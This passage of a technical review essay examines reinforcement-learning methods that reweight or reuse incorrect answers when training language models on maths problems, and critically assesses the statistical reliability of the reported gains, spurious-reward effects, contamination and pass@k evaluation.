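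Feng and colleagues trained two models on MATH and DAPO-Math problems, with two runs per method. On the MATH test set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@1 was 54.1 percent with GRPO and 56.6 with LENS, and its pass@16 was 72.7 and 75.3. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.5 points at k = 1 and 1.8 at k = 16. To separate the sources of the gain, they trained Llama once per variant on a different mix of problems:

| Incorrect answers with adjusted rewards | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
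|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 56.9 | 82.8 |
| In mixed groups only | 57.4 | 83.2 |
| In all-incorrect groups only | 58.1 | 83.4 |
| In both | 58.6 | 83.4 |

The all-incorrect groups appear to contribute more than the mixed ones, which is hard to believe given the formula. With groups of 16, the adjusted rewards in an all-incorrect group lie between −1/16 and 0, so no advantage can exceed 0.015 in size, compared with a typical size of 1 in GRPO's mixed groups. Weights of 0.015 or less should hardly affect training. Unless the code uses larger weights than the paper gives, much of the 1.3-point gain at k = 1 is probably variation between single runs.

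### CIPO

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed answer as part of a new task. Its method, CIPO (Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization), gives the policy the original problem and one of the policy's own earlier answers, described as a candidate solution of unknown correctness. The policy writes eight new solutions, the verifier marks them, and the trainer computes GRPO advantages within this new group. The update combines these correction groups with the ordinary ones.

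This can produce a signal where the original group had none. If seeing a nearly correct attempt raises the model's chance of success from 1 to 10 percent, the share of groups with at least one correct answer rises from 8 to 57 percent. An attempt that is far from correct would raise it less, so CIPO can distinguish failures that a uniform penalty treats alike. Unlike in LENS, the signal still comes from the verifier.

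CIPO as published mostly avoids all-incorrect groups. It takes its candidate solutions first from prompts with three to six correct answers out of eight, and uses other prompts only if these run out. At the initial settings, each step needs 90 incorrect answers and 38 correct ones. Each preferred prompt supplies two to five incorrect answers, so 18 to 45 such prompts in a batch of 128 can provide all 90.

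Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was

| Training | Rollouts per step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.8 |
| GRPO | 1,024 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, twice as many prompts | 2,048 | 59.7 |
| GRPO, twice as many rollouts per prompt | 2,048 | 61.1 |
| CIPO | 2,048 | 64.4 |
| CIPO without the preference for medium difficulty | 2,048 | 61.0 |
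| CIPO without the extra penalty for spoiling a correct answer | 2,048 | 57.4 |

CIPO scored 3.3 points higher than the better GRPO run with the same number of rollouts. At k = 32, it averaged 85.6 percent over three competitions, against 79.4 percent for the best GRPO run. After CIPO, the policy also corrected 75.4 percent of the mathematical solutions in CriticBench, a test of criticising and correcting answers, compared with 70.7 percent after GRPO.

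The ablation without the preference for medium difficulty is the most relevant to all-incorrect groups, because it draws candidates from every prompt, including those the policy never solved. In this ablation, CIPO no longer outperformed GRPO. Failures on the hardest prompts may be too far from a solution to be worth correcting, but this run also took more correct answers from easy prompts, which could have lowered accuracy too.

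CIPO also gives the policy some correct candidates, and subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the policy turns one into an incorrect answer. This penalty matters even more, since CIPO did worse than GRPO without it.

### Methods that need a correct answer in the group

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) proposes Bilateral Context Conditioning (BICC), which also shows the policy its earlier answers but generates no new ones. When the trainer computes the current probability of a correct answer, it adds incorrect answers from the same group to the prompt, and for an incorrect answer it adds correct ones. The policy thus learns to assign a higher probability to correct answers after seeing incorrect ones, and a lower probability to incorrect answers after seeing correct ones. At test time it sees only the problem, so any benefit has to carry over through the shared weights.

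Li and colleagues added BICC to GRPO and five of its variants on two models of about 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points in 54 of 56 comparisons and fell by 0.1 in the other two. With GRPO and groups of eight, Qwen3-4B went from 91.4 to 92.2 percent on MATH500, and Phi-4-mini went from 76.2 to 78.1 percent. The text that BICC adds makes the training inputs about 1.4 times as long.

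An all-incorrect group contains no correct answer to put in the prompt, so BICC falls back to GRPO, which gives every answer an advantage of zero. The optional second part of the method adjusts the baseline by the covariance between an answer's reward and the change in its log-probability. That covariance is zero when all rewards are equal, so the advantages stay at zero.

The method in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. The policy rewrites a failed solution by keeping the text up to the error, explaining the mistake and continuing correctly. It uses a correct answer from the same group as a guide, so the method skips prompts with too few correct answers.

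A group can also be all incorrect because the reference answer is wrong, and the example that Li and colleagues use to illustrate BICC contains an error that could cause this. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer n such that n² + 2n + 2 is divisible by 7, and they describe n = 2 as part of the correct solution. But n = 2 gives 10, and no other integer works either, because the expression equals (n + 1)² + 1 and a square never leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. If a training set contained this problem with 2 as its answer, the verifier would reject every sound solution, and any penalty on the group would discourage correct reasoning.

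## How far the published comparisons can be trusted

Many of the reported gains from reweighting incorrect answers amount to one or two extra problems on a small benchmark. In the tables of Zhu and colleagues, Weighted-REINFORCE has a pass@256 of 56.7 percent on AIME 2025 and GRPO has 50.0 percent, or 17 of the 30 problems against 15. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the gap between 100 and 97.5 percent is one problem.

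Even if Weighted-REINFORCE solved both extra AIME problems and missed none that GRPO solved, its lead could easily be due to chance. When two equally good methods differ on two problems, the same method solves both half the time. To pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a method has to solve at least six problems that the other misses and miss none that the other solves, a lead of 20 points on AIME 2025. The gap between NSR and PSR on MATH is much more reliable. At k = 256 it is 5.7 points, which would be about 28 problems even on MATH-500, a widely used subset of 500 problems.

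### What repeated sampling fixes

Sampling many answers to each problem makes pass@1 precise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. The upper figure can't be right for AIME 2024, because independent sampling on 30 problems gives a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The values for that benchmark in their main results table are more plausible, with a maximum of 8.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on benchmarks this small.

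For the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, the same table gives a standard deviation of about 3 points on AIME 2025. Averaging 256 samples per problem, as Zhu and colleagues did, reduces that to about 0.2 points. Pass@256 computed from exactly 256 samples involves no such averaging, because a problem counts as solved if any one sample is correct. A problem that the policy solves 0.3 percent of the time has a 54 percent chance of counting as solved. If a policy has four such problems, its pass@256 score on AIME varies by about one problem, or 3.3 points, from one evaluation to the next. Drawing several times as many samples as k would reduce this noise.

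Sampling more answers per problem doesn't make a set of 30 problems representative. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, it beat its base model by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Hardware also affects scores. Across five computing clusters, accuracy on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, another model trained with reinforcement learning, and by up to 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, even with several seeds. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), results on AIME 2025 can differ even between two sets of five runs.

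All of this concerns repeated evaluation of one trained model. Training again from the same starting point would produce a different policy, and sampling the first policy more often doesn't show how the second would perform. Nan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with both GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE, which provides an indirect check. In their runs, GRPO solved 16 AIME 2025 problems at k = 256 and Weighted-REINFORCE solved 15, the reverse of the original ranking.

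Significance tests often miss the variation between training runs. Tang and colleagues mark A3PO's gains as statistically significant and give an error of about 0.8 points for most averages. They evaluated each test set 32 times. On the AIME, a single evaluation has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and dividing that by √32 gives roughly the reported error. Such a test can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that A3PO would win again after retraining. They also chose each method's best checkpoint from about 60, using the same benchmarks. The highest of 60 independent scores is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice alone could add nearly two points. It raises every method's score, but more so for methods whose scores fluctuate more.

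### Differences between the runs

Even a gap that persists after retraining may have a cause other than the weight on incorrect answers, because changing that weight also changes the size of the update. When Tang and colleagues multiplied the penalties by five, they changed both the balance between rewards and penalties and the size of the gradient. Doubling the rewards gave similar curves to halving the penalties, which suggests that scale mattered little, at least for their optimiser and for multipliers that stay constant during training.

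One-sided training also changes the number of rollouts behind each update. Zhu and colleagues used batches of 8,192 rollouts. At a solve rate of 75 percent, PSR trains on the 6,144 correct ones and NSR on the 2,048 incorrect ones. The two updates have the same average on fresh rollouts, but PSR's is about 1.7 times as noisy, judging by the average squared weight. If most of the gradient is noise and the optimiser is Adam, NSR makes about 1.7 times as much useful progress per step at the same learning rate. On prompts with a solve rate of 25 percent, PSR has this advantage instead. Comparing the two after equal numbers of steps therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's sign.

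The methods in the same experiments differ in more than which answers they train on. Only GRPO and PPO had a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues argue that such penalties often have a negligible effect, although dropping this one improved their PSR and NSR runs. GRPO also normalised its advantages. They had to switch normalisation off for PSR and NSR, because subtracting the mean from identical rewards would have left nothing to train on. A GRPO run without the penalty would show how much of NSR's lead at large k comes from the penalty.

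New methods may also get more tuning than their baselines. Tang and colleagues report a search over three of A3PO's settings: the share of tokens it reweights, the starting weight and how fast the weight decays. They report no similar search for the baselines. GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B-Base is 32.4 percent in their table and 39.5 percent in that of Luo and colleagues. This 7.1-point difference is larger than A3PO's 5.4-point gain over the GRPO baseline in Tang and colleagues' table.

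### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Most of these comparisons use Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-Math can improve even when the rewards carry no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500. The gains, in percentage points, were

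| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 | – |
| A chosen wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| A final answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 | +10.3 |

In the third row, training used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rollouts were rewarded for giving that answer. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

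Rewards assigned by coin toss should have no average effect on fresh rollouts, because they are independent of the answer and the average of ∇log π is zero. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. A token that had a probability of 90 percent at sampling can never reach the upper clipping limit, so clipping never removes its rewards. If its probability falls below 0.8 times the sampling value, clipping removes the penalties and the remaining rewards push it back up. A token that started at 1 percent can pass the upper limit, and then only the penalties remain. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the policy already does often.

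For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is reasoning in Python code without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, and those without it 28.0 percent. The shift to code can't explain the whole improvement, because even if every answer had used code at the same accuracy, overall accuracy would have risen only from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, about half of the gain from random rewards.

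Contamination is another explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces the gains to test problems that Qwen had seen in pre-training. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this into the hypothesis that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

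Part of the gain may also come from a poor starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen models before RL training. Training can then recover ability that the format had hidden. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web post that accompanies Shao and colleagues' experiments, an irrelevant prompt alone raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with rewards assigned by coin toss.

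Neither code reasoning nor contamination explains all the gains from uninformative rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that these rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, although Llama almost never reasons in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources, and concluded that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy. Gupta and Joshi also describe evidence that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and that stronger models benefit more whatever their family. They consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

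*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reported a test in which a version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of maths problems. Final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the usual instruction to solve a maths problem accompanied the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out behaviour the model already has, and some random updates make that behaviour more usable.

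### What this means for penalties on incorrect answers

An improvement over an untrained Qwen model is weak evidence that the policy learned from its mistakes. NSR raised MATH accuracy by 12.5 points. Shao and colleagues got a larger gain by assigning rewards at random, although their model started from a lower score. On AIME 2025, NSR gained 3.9 points at k = 1, which is within the range they found for uninformative rewards. Their model also improved when they rewarded selected wrong answers, which is nearly the opposite of NSR.

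Differences between PSR and NSR are better evidence, because both runs used the same model, data and prompts. Contamination can still affect these differences at large k. If a model has seen a problem, a memorised answer may turn up in one of 256 samples, so PSR's lower coverage on MATH could partly be due to producing memorised answers less often. The cleanest control would penalise the same number of rollouts on each prompt as NSR does, but choose them at random. If that run matched NSR, the information in the verifier's marks could not explain NSR's gains.

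A study can test several models that all belong to one family. Tang and colleagues tested three, all based on Qwen: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (a fine-tuned version of the first), and Qwen3-8B-Base. The Llama results of Feng and colleagues and the Code World Model experiments of Decugis and colleagues are therefore more informative about other families than another Qwen run would be.

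### The dispute over pass@k

The case for penalties relies heavily on pass@k at large k, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a measure of exploration. The argument over this measure goes back to April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models beat their base models at k = 1 but lose this lead at large k, where they often fall behind. They concluded that RLVR mainly raises the probability of good answers that the base model can already produce.

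Tang and colleagues call this the sharpening view. They contrast it with the discovery view of *ProRL* (2025), in which long training uncovers reasoning patterns that repeated sampling from the base model does not produce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* offers some support for discovery. On its clean arithmetic problems, Qwen trained with correct rewards scored higher than the base model did with the best of 16 attempts, though the base model might have caught up with more attempts.

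Hochlehnert and colleagues also questioned the loss of variety. They compared trained models with their baselines at k = 1, 5 and 10 and found no consistent decline. But their figures partly fit the pattern Yue and colleagues described. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, led its baseline on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at k = 1, 0.6 at k = 5 and 0.2 at k = 10. On AMC23, a lead of 6.1 points became a deficit of 1.7. The comparison stops at ten attempts, so it can't show what happens at 256.

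In July 2026, Decugis and colleagues described the whole curve with a formula:

pass@k = exp(−a · (k + c)^(−b))

A smaller a means fewer failures overall, and a larger b means that extra attempts help more. On LiveCodeBench, b fell during training under every weighting except those designed to improve pass@k. The pass@k curves of a base model and a trained model can therefore easily cross. For example, if c = 0, a base model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 trails a trained model with a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 by 37 to 67 percent at k = 1. The curves meet near k = 98, and at k = 256 the base model leads by 93.9 to 92.7 percent.

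Decugis and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Barakat and colleagues, which found that optimising pass@1 and optimising pass@k can push a policy in opposite directions. Some loss at large k would then result from improving single attempts, however the method treats incorrect answers.

### What pass@k leaves out

A crossing doesn't prove that the trained model has lost the ability to solve anything. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 72 to 12 percent, even though it can still produce the solution. Pass@256 mostly measures whether success probabilities are above a few tenths of a percent.

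Sampling settings can exclude solutions that still have substantial probability under the policy. Zhu and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.6 and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95 percent. Suppose a position has two plausible tokens and the software applies the temperature first, as is usual. If the policy gives them probabilities of 85 and 15 percent, the second token appears in about 5 percent of samples, but at 86 and 14 percent it never appears. These settings therefore penalise a policy whose probabilities have become more concentrated, such as PSR's, far more than sampling from its unmodified probabilities would. Decugis and colleagues instead evaluated at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off.

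Lucky guesses matter more as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time, or on about seven problems out of 30. Real policies don't guess uniformly, but a more varied policy can score higher just because its guesses are more scattered.

A higher pass@k also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has gained a new ability. GRPO and NSR raised Qwen3-4B's non-thinking scores at every k up to 64, but the model already had this ability in thinking mode.

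Exploration during training differs from coverage on a test set. Exploration is useful if the policy finds correct answers to training problems and later updates can build on them. One could test whether NSR preserves useful exploration by training the PSR and NSR checkpoints further with the same method. If it does, the NSR checkpoint should end with the higher accuracy, including at k = 1.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

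Such a comparison would vary only the relative weight on correct and incorrect answers. All runs would share the starting model, prompts, number of rollouts, number of updates per batch, clipping limits and reference penalty. The multiplier on ∇p would be constant across solve rates, as it is in Zhu and colleagues' weighting for any λ, so that changing the balance doesn't change the emphasis on hard or easy prompts. The learning rate would need equal tuning for every method, and results would be compared both after equal numbers of steps and after the policies had moved equally far from the starting model.

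A reliable comparison would need to repeat the training runs with different seeds. If scores vary by 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference 80 percent of the time takes about nine runs per method. The models should come from several families, including one with public training data, and the test should contain hundreds of problems written after the models' training cutoffs.

For pass@k, the evaluation would draw many more samples than the largest k, choose each policy's temperature using problems outside the evaluation set, and check the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Two further runs would help interpret the results. One would assign marks at random, and the other would set λ = 1, which is ordinary REINFORCE and is missing from Zhu and colleagues' table.
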